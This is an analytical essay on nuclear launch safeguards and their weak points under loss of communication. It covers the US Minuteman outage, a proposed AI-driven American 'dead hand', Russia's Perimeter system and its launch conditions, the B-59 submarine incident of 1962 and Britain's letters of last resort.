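Blair wrote in *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* (Gulf News, 2017) that the crews could not have fired these missiles on a president's order. The Air Force insisted that it had never lost the ability to launch, according to the Associated Press (2010). Both can be true, because an aircraft could have sent the command by radio. *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, an independent defence of the Air Force published by the Federation of American Scientists, concedes that nobody had readied those aircraft, because there was no war. It also notes that the missiles carried only about 3 percent of the country's ready warheads. Still,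 the 45-minute outage was longer than a Russian missile's flight, which would matter in a surprise attack.

Blair worried more about the opposite error, an unauthorised launch. During the outage the launch centres could neither see nor cancel an attempt to fire the missiles. If a forged order had reached the missiles by radio or cable, they would have launched after about half an hour, the time allowed for a crew to cancel it. Security teams could have disabled them by hand at the silos, but not within that time. Television cameras showed that all 50 missiles were in place, but Cronk reports that physically inspecting the sites took several hours.

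The Air Force replied that there was never a danger of an unauthorised launch, that several other safeguards had kept working and that it had found no sign of tampering. Blair called his scenario remote and did not claim that silence alone could launch a missile. A forger would still have needed the unlock codes. But the Air Force's assurance depends on those codes, because the second safeguard, the crew's ability to cancel a launch order, was lost for 45 minutes. An attacker who already had the codes, perhaps from an insider, would have had a reason to cause such a silence.

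President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses. Its results remain classified, but officials told Blair that investigators had found a way for hackers to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which the Air Force would have needed days or weeks to repair. The command links would still have worked, but the crews would have received a launch order for missiles that could not fly.

Military officials told Blair that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that outsiders might be able to take control of a transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy then required crews to verify any unexpected order through a second source before acting on it. This is a good defence against forged orders, but it also means that an enemy who attacks without warning can keep a submarine from launching its missiles by blocking only the confirmation.

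### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that stealthy cruise missiles, and hypersonic ones that might strike six minutes after launch, may soon leave the president no time to give an order. Both men worked at institutions that teach nuclear strategy to the military. They listed three options: build forces that can absorb a first strike, plan to strike first on intelligence of an attack, or threaten Russia and China with equally short warning until they negotiate. They then suggested a fourth, an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved and direct the forces to carry it out.

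Lowther and McGiffin said their system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack, without needing silence as a trigger. They contrasted it with Perimeter, which they regarded as a dead man's switch. Killing the president or jamming his radio would no longer prevent a response, so an attacker who wanted to cause a war or stop the retaliation would have to target the sensors instead.

Critics responded within weeks. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button, and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued against reviving the idea of an American dead hand. The objection most relevant to an attacker's options is that someone could spoof the warning system by feeding it false data that shows an attack that is not happening. Blair raised a similar danger for the existing system, in which hackers might corrupt the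 data that the president sees, though the president could at least doubt that data.

The record of American missile-warning systems gives grounds for concern. Borja reports that American infrared satellites register some 8,000 events a year, of which about 200 are missile launches. Documents released in 2016 showed that the satellite system had security problems and that testers had never completed a trial attack on it. In June 1980 a failed computer chip filled a Strategic Air Command display with nonexistent Soviet missiles. Bomber crews were told to start their engines, and officers recognised the error because the number of missiles changed erratically. A program could check for that fault once somebody had thought of it, but an enemy forging data would try to make the numbers follow a plausible pattern.

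Lowther replied that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the original article's title was meant to draw readers in and that its argument was far more nuanced. He and McGiffin gave a fuller answer five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Under their proposal, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the warning and remind the president of the chosen response. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic mode and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a human would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin also pointed to the existing practice of confirming a launch with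 both infrared satellites and radar.

Requiring satellites and radar to agree is a real obstacle to spoofing, because an attacker has to deceive both at once. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps less. It guards against a flaw in one program, but algorithms that read the same false data may all reach the same false answer. When the algorithms disagree, the decision returns to a human. An attacker can cause that disagreement by disrupting one sensor, and may already have killed or cut off the human. The proposal would therefore leave the United States open to a false trigger and would not fully prevent paralysis.

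### Modernisation and cyber risk in 2025 and 2026

The United States has not adopted the idea. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. In late 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also made a non-binding agreement that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

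But the system around that human is changing. The Pentagon is replacing the Minuteman force and renewing the computers, radios and aircraft that carry its orders. In 2020 Blair described the network as a patchwork that the Pentagon had neglected for decades while it spent on weapons. Borja disputes the claim, sometimes made by officers, that the equipment's age protects it because nobody can hack a floppy disk. She points out that criminals were already spreading malicious software by floppy disk in 1989. But she also expects replacement to bring new weaknesses, as the military buys commercial parts from long international supply chains and connects more systems to one another. New equipment can also fail without being attacked. In 2015 tests of new satellite terminals for nuclear orders, some emergency messages arrived corrupted and others did not arrive at all.

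The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (January 2026) treats the command system's weaknesses, its modernisation and artificial intelligence as a single problem, and works through a hypothetical first strike on the United States. The new concern is more that software will shape what people believe before they decide than that a machine will launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI tools across the warning and command network may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. By law a person makes the decision, but that person has about six minutes and no independent way to check the information on the screens.

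## Perimeter, the Soviet and Russian backup launch system

Soviet planners wanted their leaders to be able to wait until the first warheads had exploded before deciding whether to retaliate, whereas an American president may have to decide within minutes of a warning. They also wanted someone else to be able to order retaliation if the leaders died. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, is one part of what they built. It broadcasts a launch order from rockets in flight after an attack has destroyed the ordinary command links. Its nickname, "Dead Hand", often refers to the whole procedure by which officers in a reserve command post can order a nuclear strike when they can no longer reach their government. That procedure is a default-to-launch rule, because losing contact helps give the officers authority to strike, but several conditions must be met first.

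Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, traces the preference for waiting to a quarrel between Soviet missile designers in the late 1960s (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). A government commission settled the quarrel by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. Launching on warning looked too risky, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders and would have seen incoming missiles late. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. But retaliating after an attack requires a way to get the launch order through once the warheads have exploded.

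### From the first warning to the launch

In peacetime, the launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agree, they use their terminals, the Russian "nuclear suitcases", to send what Podvig calls the preliminary command. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a terminal, and codes from two of the three are enough. Podvig knows of no reliable information about who has to be on the call, though he is almost certain a Soviet general secretary could not have ordered a launch alone.

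The preliminary command makes the communication channels able to carry a launch order and authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions. It does not launch anything itself. The General Staff then waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Leaders who are still alive and in contact can order retaliation at that point or decide against it.

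If the leaders are silent, the reserve post can take over. Its officers must first establish that they have lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, and that nuclear explosions have occurred. They can then send a launch order using the post's own authorisation codes, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

Perimeter is one of several channels for sending it. Like their American counterparts, its command rockets transmit the order in flight. The first was a converted silo missile, and mobile versions followed, as Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian opposition figure, relates in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). Surviving silo missiles that receive the order launch without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system can also reach mobile missile units, submarines and bombers,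 writes Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*

Leaving out the rockets and missiles, the reserve post's rule is a conjunction of four conditions:

Launch order = P and S and E and D

P means that the leaders have sent the preliminary command, S means silence from both the leadership and the central command post, E means confirmed nuclear explosions, and D means that the officers in the reserve post decide to send the order. If any of the four is missing, the post sends nothing. A fully automatic version would require only P, S and E.

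Very little of this comes from official publications. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin regards nearly everything else as rumour, which seems too sweeping. Much of the detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command and control and published a book about it in 2003. Podvig follows him for most of the sequence, although what Podvig calls the preliminary command combines two steps that Yarynich described separately. The evidence for each part is uneven:

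| Part of the procedure | What the public account rests on | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary command | Yarynich's book, which Podvig follows | Which leaders must agree, and how they would withdraw it |
| Loss of contact | Yarynich's book and Podvig's own research | How long the silence must last |
| Nuclear explosions | Yarynich's book and Podvig's own research | Which sensors report them, and how many explosions are enough |
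| Decision by officers | Yarynich's testimony, with support from a Soviet memorandum of 1985 | How free the officers are to refuse |
| Command rockets | Several accounts that agree, and Karakayev's confirmation that Perimeter exists | How many would survive an attack |
| Artificial intelligence software that weighs the evidence | Unconfirmed reports that Ryabikhin passes on | Whether it exists at all |

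Even the starting date varies. Ryabikhin takes 1986 from the Russian defence ministry's website, while Khodorkovsky gives January 1985.

### Could jamming alone set it off?

Jamming can meet only one of Perimeter's launch conditions, the loss of command links. In peacetime the system lacks prior authorization, so if an enemy silenced every link in Russia, the reserve post would still have no authority to launch and the launch equipment would be unable to carry out an order.

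To supply P, the enemy would have to steal the leaders' codes or give the leaders a reason to send the preliminary command themselves. The second may be easier. Podvig points out that the threshold for sending the command is not prohibitively high, because it is not a launch order. Normally the leaders would send it only after the early-warning system had detected a missile attack, so the enemy would have to fake an attack convincingly or wait for a false alarm. In a bad enough crisis, the leaders might also send it before any warning, because the reserve post can do nothing if they die before sending it.

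Once command P is in force, a launch no longer needs the consent of a living leader. Silence from Moscow prevents the reserve post from acting before the command goes out, but counts towards a launch afterwards. If the alarm turns out to be false, the leaders will want to withdraw the command. Unless it lapses by itself, they need a working link to do so, and the jammer may have cut it.

S is the easiest condition to imitate, because the enemy doesn't have to forge anything. But he does have to cut the reserve post off from two separate authorities, on every channel linking it to them, which is much harder than jamming one radio frequency. Officers in a sealed bunker would then struggle to tell whether their leaders were dead or just unable to reach them.

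E is much harder. The enemy would have to falsify the sensor reports or explode a nuclear weapon. But a state that has already decided to use a few nuclear weapons will meet this condition anyway. If it also jams Russian communications, it can shift the decision from living leaders to the reserve post, much as an attacker could once have shifted the decision to America's predelegated generals. Podvig, citing an interview with a Soviet participant, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated at all for a single detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. If the reserve post instead ordered an all-out strike while the leaders were still alive, the launch would be a false trigger, even though the explosions were real.

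S and E are also less independent than they look, because nuclear explosions disrupt communications. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition had a one in a hundred chance of arising in a crisis while the leaders were still alive. The chance of both would be one in ten thousand if they were unrelated, but one in a hundred if whatever caused the explosions always cut the links too. The American bomb alarms had shown the same weakness during the 1965 power cut.

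Podvig reports that Perimeter's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But this standard does not cover mistakes by a reserve post acting under the preliminary command, because that post would have authority to launch.

The enemy would then need only D, which would mean convincing a group of officers who would already be mostly convinced by their circumstances. The officers would know that their leaders had thought an attack likely enough to send the preliminary command, their lines would be dead, and their instruments would show explosions. Their best protection against a mistake would be to wait as long as their orders and nerves allowed.

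So jamming alone could not make Perimeter fire. But if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command and a nuclear weapon had already gone off, jamming could supply the last missing condition before the officers' decision.

An enemy who wants to prevent retaliation has an easier task in one respect, because he only has to block one of the launch conditions. He could kill the leaders before they send the preliminary command, so that the reserve post never receives authority to launch, or kill them later with conventional weapons, so that there are no nuclear explosions for it to detect. He could also try to disable the sensors or destroy the post. A sudden or non-nuclear attack on the leadership could therefore still cause the paralysis that Perimeter was meant to prevent.

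### The automatic version

Western readers first learned of the system in the early 1990s from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer. His accounts gave machines a larger role than Yarynich later did. In one article he wrote that radio stations near Moscow could launch the command rockets, which could then launch almost the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". A reader quoted this passage in a comment on *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Podvig replied that individual missiles could leave their silos without help from their crews, but that Blair had confused this with a machine deciding to launch them.

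According to Khodorkovsky, Blair's source was Yarynich, who later made clear that people in a protected command post made the final decision. Both men accepted that missiles would launch automatically after the order. They disagreed only about the decision to give that order, which determines whether Perimeter is a backup radio or a doomsday machine.

Soviet designers considered a more dangerous arrangement. The Insider describes a version in which the leaders would activate Perimeter in advance, and its command rockets would then launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. If an enemy had jammed that order or a fault had blocked it, the system would have started a nuclear war without any explosion to confirm that one had begun. The designers dropped the idea because they feared that nobody would be able to halt the process. Some of the confusion about whether Perimeter is fully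 automatic may come from people who knew only this design, though that is a guess.

The best document on the question is a 1985 internal memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry. Writing about ways to make the strategic forces more effective, he complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He added in parentheses that the adversary should receive notice of it.

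The memorandum is good evidence that the system did not work automatically in 1985, because an official would hardly complain about the neglect of a proposal that the government had already adopted. Podvig concludes that the system has never worked automatically. The memorandum cannot establish this for later years, so that part of his conclusion rests on the absence of evidence to the contrary.

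Belyakov's proposal would have changed an attacker's task considerably. Podvig presumes that the leaders would have switched to the automatic mode by sending the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, instead of after a missile attack was detected. The command could then have been in force for days or weeks, and a launch would no longer have required the detection of an attack. The notice to the enemy was presumably meant to discourage a strike on the leadership. But the enemy, and any third party who learned of the notice, would also have known that the only remaining conditions for a launch were silent command links and explosions.

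### An order that most units ignored

An episode from the mid-1970s is the best evidence that Soviet officers could recognise a bad order. A technical malfunction automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central post down to the missile divisions. One division raised its readiness. All the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not carry it out.

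Podvig takes the story from Yarynich, who called the order a preliminary command, and Podvig repeats that phrase in his 2026 article. In the 2025 paper, however, he explains that Yarynich meant something different by it. The order raised the forces' alert level but did not enable a launch or give a reserve post any power, so the episode was not a near miss for P.

It also happened about ten years before Perimeter entered service, when an order passed through several levels of command and people at each level could question it. Perimeter was designed to bypass those levels. When a command rocket sends a launch order straight to a silo, no regiment or division can treat it as an error, and only the officers in the reserve post have a chance to refuse.

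If the officers in the 1970s doubted the order because the world outside seemed calm, they might also have disbelieved a genuine alert of an attack launched without a preceding crisis.

### The bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen

One of the reserve command posts, officially named Object 1335, lies inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Soviet engineers began building it in 1982 to withstand a direct nuclear strike, and chose the mountain partly because radio waves pass unusually well through its rock. Russia has other reserve posts, including some aboard aircraft.

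On 26 September 2026 Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, published a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement documents that the journalists collected from a public database. From 2018 the defence ministry placed thousands of orders for the bunker complex in the Urals. By August 2024 these included at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and around 600 kilometres of electrical cable, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026), though The Insider puts the steel at about 20,000 tonnes. The complex has at least 24 underground spaces, and its main entrance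 is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. In 2019 the ministry bought cooling equipment with a capacity of about five megawatts, which would suit a site with many transmitters and computers.

Danwatch wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that the bunker was dormant, and that Russia had now reactivated the system. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told the reporters that the simplest explanation was that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". The Kremlin did not answer their questions.

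Orders for steel and cable show the project's size but not the conditions for a launch, so for those the investigators relied on articles by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to develop Perimeter and returned to work on its modernisation in the mid-2000s, wrote in 2022 that preparations were under way to place its automation system on experimental duty at the site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. Khalin has also written that the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode a person still takes the final decision, while in the automatic mode the sequence can run without a human decision once the leaders have activated it and the programmed conditions hold.

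Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quotes, rejected the idea of a revival. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. In his view, Russia has substantially upgraded one command post without changing the principles of its command system, and it is normal for a nuclear power to want a command post that can survive an attack. He has good evidence for continuity. The Dossier Center found a photograph of a poster with the history of the military unit at the site, which has operated for years without a shutdown, and Karakayev said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Andreyev's date can fit this account if it was the new equipment that went on duty in 2023. "Reactivated" therefore looks like the wrong word, although the large building project is otherwise well documented.

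Khalin's remark about the two modes is harder to dismiss, since he worked on the system. But he was describing what the equipment can do, which doesn't show that anyone has switched on the automatic mode. Podvig adds that the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s. He also doubts that the difference between automatic and human launch matters much at a reserve post. If the rule is to launch when a set of conditions holds, having an officer deep in a mountain turn a key when a red light comes on differs little from launching automatically.

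Podvig is probably right about an officer who follows the procedure exactly. But in the 1970s all but one of the command centres departed from it, and Podvig himself cites their staff as people who acted sensibly. An officer can decide that the pattern of explosions looks odd, or wait ten more minutes for a line to come back, while a circuit waits only if its designer thought of it. The argument for keeping D is therefore stronger than Podvig allows, particularly if the leaders have sent the preliminary command early and on weak evidence.

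### Automation in early warning

Podvig thinks automation is dangerous in assessing early-warning data and, in the Russian case, in sending the preliminary command, and that people are worrying about the wrong stage. Machines already do much of this work, and a person who approves whatever appears on the screen adds no real check.

The best-known Soviet false alarm shows how a person can catch a warning system's error. On 26 September 1983 a computer that processed satellite data reported several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches. He also thought that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the alarm as false. Podvig believes that the higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm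 as false even if Petrov had not, and that the worst they could have done was to send the preliminary command.

Ryabikhin writes that designers later removed the visual channel and left the judgement to the algorithm. They reasoned that highly qualified specialists had written and tested it, while an operator had less training and might be upset. If this account is right, an officer in Petrov's position today lacks one of the checks Petrov used. The designers had a point about tired and frightened operators, but an algorithm that misreads sunlight, as the Soviet one reportedly did in difficult lighting, will make the same mistake again under the same conditions.

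A false warning does not require a skilled attacker. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The exercise simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. Anyone able to put similar data into the network on purpose could give the leaders a reason to send the preliminary command, which jamming cannot do.

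### Yarynich's case for the system

Yarynich argued that Perimeter makes a mistaken nuclear war less likely. Without such a backup, a leader who receives a doubtful warning will start a war by mistake if he launches at once and the warning is false. If he waits and the warning is true, he may die before giving the order, and his country may never retaliate. A reserve post makes waiting much less risky, because the leader can send the preliminary command and wait. If warheads arrive, the post can retaliate without him; otherwise, the missiles stay where they are. An informant in a 2009 Wired article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive*, likewise says that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

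The argument holds even if the system is secret. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine is useless because nobody has told the Americans about it. Secrecy defeats the purpose of a machine built to deter an enemy, but a system meant to calm a country's own leaders only requires that those leaders know about it. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States.

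Perimeter reduces the pressure to launch early only if leaders expect a reserve post, some command rockets and enough missiles to survive. Soviet planners could accept very heavy losses because they wanted to hit a fairly small number of targets. According to a document that Podvig cites, they assumed that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. But if Russia's leaders came to suspect that an enemy had penetrated the sensors or could collapse the bunkers, the pressure to launch early would return. On this reasoning, the hardened bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen makes a hasty launch less likely.

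Russia's official doctrine has become less reassuring since 2020, when it began to allow the use of nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. A 2024 revision added massed launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing, since the reasons that led the Soviet Union to wait for explosions have not changed. A leader who did launch on such data would not benefit from a system that lets him wait.

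The historical record only weakly supports the argument. The false alarms of 1978 and 1983 did not lead to a launch, but both came before Perimeter entered service, so it cannot have kept the leaders calm. The one well-known case since then was in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his terminal. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source confirmed the story, and no account of the day describes anyone sending the preliminary command. He attributes the restraint in these cases largely to the policy of riding out an attack and to the operators' low opinion of their own warning system.

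The preliminary command also carries a risk that Yarynich's argument tends to obscure. The more harmless the command seems, the more readily leaders will send it on a doubtful warning. While it is in force, their silence no longer prevents a launch, and the country depends on its explosion sensors and a few officers inside a mountain to prevent one.

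## Submarine commanders out of contact

The officers in Perimeter's reserve post would have instruments to detect nuclear explosions, but a submarine captain who loses contact with his government knows only what he can hear through the hull or pick up by radio. If he carries nuclear weapons, he may have to decide for himself whether a war has begun. Valentin Savitsky, captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, faced this situation on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. Britain has since planned for it by placing a sealed letter from the prime minister on each of its missile submarines, for the commander to open if he concludes that the British state has ceased to function.

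### What B-59's captain could hear

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Their orders came from Moscow by radio, and to exchange messages a boat had to come up to periscope depth, where American ships and aircraft could find it more easily. Aleksei Dubivko, commander of the sister boat B-36, wrote in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that the link was unstable so far from home, and that when he had to surface he reported it 48 times before headquarters answered. Headquarters told him to keep his conventional weapons ready but sent no news of the crisis. He expected the combat signal at any hour and believed he could shoot first only if he heard it promptly.

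The crews got their news from American public radio. Dubivko's English speakers heard that President Kennedy had announced a blockade and that camps for Russian prisoners were being built in Florida. Another captain, quoted by Sherwin in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, remembered Moscow as "totally jammed", as though the city did not exist. He may have meant only that he could hear nothing, and neither man's account shows that the Americans were jamming the signal.

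Once B-59 went deep, it could no longer pick up American radio stations either. Savitsky's only information then came from his sonar operators, who counted 14 ships following him, and from the sound of explosions close to the hull.

### Explosions meant as a signal

On 23 October, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, instructed the Navy to use practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. The charges were supposed to be harmless. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Navy notice the next day said that a submerged submarine should surface on an easterly course when it heard four or five of them. The State Department sent the notice to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the captains later said it never reached them. The American crews had orders not to attack, but some dropped real hand grenades anyway.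 An American officer who hunted B-59 acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarine.

The pursuit also kept B-59 out of radio contact. A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water and must come near the surface to recharge them. The Americans tried to keep B-59 down until its batteries ran out, and Savitsky had no radio while he stayed deep to hide. The Americans wanted him to surface and were not trying to cut him off from Moscow, so this was not induced silence in the strict sense. However, an enemy who wanted to isolate a submarine could use the same tactic.

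Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-intercept team, says in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that the crew suffered like this for about four hours. Only the emergency lights worked, the temperature in the compartments reached 45 to 50°C, and men on duty fainted one after another. Then an explosion stronger than the others hit. Savitsky, who had failed to reach the General Staff, shouted that the war might already have started up above, and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it.

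A few days later the Americans hunted B-36 as well, and its crew heard a ship pass loudly overhead. Dubivko's recent radio sessions had convinced him that fighting had not yet begun, so he let the ship follow him to draw it away from another Soviet boat that he mistakenly thought was nearby. His situation was less frightening than Savitsky's, because Khrushchev had by then agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba and Dubivko noticed nothing aggressive in the ships' behavior. But unlike Savitsky, he also had recent word from Moscow.

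### Who could release the torpedo

The captains' written instructions allowed them to use conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or if the boat came under armed attack. Their only instructions for the nuclear torpedo came in a talk by Vice-Admiral Rassokha before they sailed. In a passage that Stricker reproduces in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4, recalled that Rassokha told them to use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull under water or on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. Ketov recalled that Rassokha also suggested using the nuclear weapons first and working out what to do afterwards.

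By Ketov's account, this was predelegation: commanders had authority in advance to fire if their submarine's hull was holed. They could then fire even if they were out of contact, but losing contact was not itself grounds for firing. B-59's hull had not been holed and Savitsky had no order to fire, so he would have exceeded his instructions by firing.

The captain of B-130 had his torpedo tubes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). If that rule held on all four boats, a captain with a holed hull and a dead radio had no authority to arm the torpedo, even though Rassokha seemed to be preparing him for that situation. An exhausted captain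 could have followed whichever version of the rules he preferred.

The submarine had some checks on the torpedo's use. The torpedo was not fully ready for combat, and the officer who guarded it slept beside it and alone held the keys for loading it. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian who interviewed several of the submariners, says two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky. But all of them were exposed to the same air and explosions as the captain.

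### Where the witnesses disagree

Orlov says the outburst happened while the submarine was submerged. In his account, Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov told Savranskaya in 2012 that the crisis came after the boat had surfaced. American aircraft were flying low over the conning tower with searchlights on, and Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

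Ketov was on another submarine, and Orlov was not on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but his only public account, a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, mentions no nuclear order. He said the aircraft fired more than 300 shells around the boat, and that the first searchlight left the captain, Savitsky, physically unable to give orders. By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the shells were landing to one side. Had he dived on instinct after the first burst, Arkhipov said, nobody below would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. Arkhipov's omission is only weak evidence that Savitsky gave no nuclear order, because he was angry with the newspaper that had first reported the episode and was defending the navy's reputation. Burr and Blanton also found that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have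 given it.

Savitsky probably did call for the nuclear torpedo, but no witness reports that anyone finished arming it. Sherwin goes too far in writing that it was about to be fired and that only Arkhipov's chance presence on board prevented this. The broader concern about submarines out of contact does not depend on this incident. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion.

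### The prime minister's letter

After a briefing on what Trident missiles can do, a new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each Vanguard-class submarine. The Navy destroys unused letters unopened when the next prime minister takes office. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) dates the practice to the early 1970s, when a sudden Soviet attack could have wiped out the whole command system, including the two "nuclear deputies" the prime minister had chosen as substitutes. As long as the command system works, the order to fire comes from a headquarters at Northwood, near London.

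Nobody can replace the prime minister's letter while a submarine is on patrol. Tony Blair was irritated to learn in 1997 that one submarine had sailed with John Major's letter. Liz Truss was in office for 50 days in 2022, when patrols were lasting about 130 days, so her letter may never have gone to sea.

Naval Gazing lists four options for a prime minister's letter of last resort: retaliate, do not retaliate, find a surviving friendly government (usually the United States or Australia) and serve under it, or leave the decision to the commander. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* adds that a prime minister can combine several. An older list, which Pollock copied into *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* from a 2002 book review, includes an attack on Moscow but no instruction to hold fire.

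No prime minister has published a letter. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, hinted that he would have ordered retaliation. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary who never had to write a letter, said he would have decided against it, as Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) noted. The system therefore has no publicly known default, and whether it defaults to launching or holding fire may change with the prime minister.

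### How a crew would decide that Britain had gone

A British commander on patrol can listen to broadcasts, but he cannot radio for instructions without risking giving away his position. The best-known test is whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, is still on the air. The story comes from the historian Peter Hennessy, whom The Independent quoted as calling it the final check before a commander opened his sealed orders. In that account he did not say how long the commander had to wait, describing the number as highly secret. Arms Control Wonk (2007) says the test lasts several days, and Business Insider reports three.

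These reports all repeat Hennessy's account, so they do not independently confirm it. Hennessy is a good source, and in 2008 he watched a launch drill on a submarine for a BBC documentary, *The Human Button*. But he had told the *Today* story years earlier, when every detail of the current arrangements was still classified, according to *United Kingdom*, a paper on British nuclear command. The test probably existed, as one check among several.

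Forces News repeats a related but less believable report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 because a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. An alert that soon makes little sense if crews are supposed to wait for days. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) points out that a storm, a power failure, poor reception or a broken receiver could also keep a crew from hearing the programme.

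The BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave service, which carried far out to sea, a few weeks before Naval Gazing's article appeared in July 2026. A crew still relying on the service would hear silence every morning. The Navy has presumably changed the procedure, but the public does not know how.

The encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, citing a Cabinet Office briefing, says that under a 1983 rule, crews of the older Polaris submarines were to open a letter from the fleet commander after an evident nuclear attack or after four hours without naval broadcasts. Four hours of jamming could therefore have led a crew to open the letter without a nuclear attack. It is unclear whether the fleet commander's letter would have sent the crew straight to the prime minister's. Naval Gazing describes the present rule as requiring both signs of an attack and an absence of orders, which is much safer.

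### Hours on B-59, days on a British submarine

| | B-59 in October 1962 | A British submarine today |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | About four hours under pursuit with failing batteries, then seconds on the tower | Reportedly several days |
| Physical locks | One officer held the keys for loading the torpedo | No lock that needs a code from shore |
| People who must agree | The captain, the torpedo officer and perhaps two others | Several officers, with the exact number secret |
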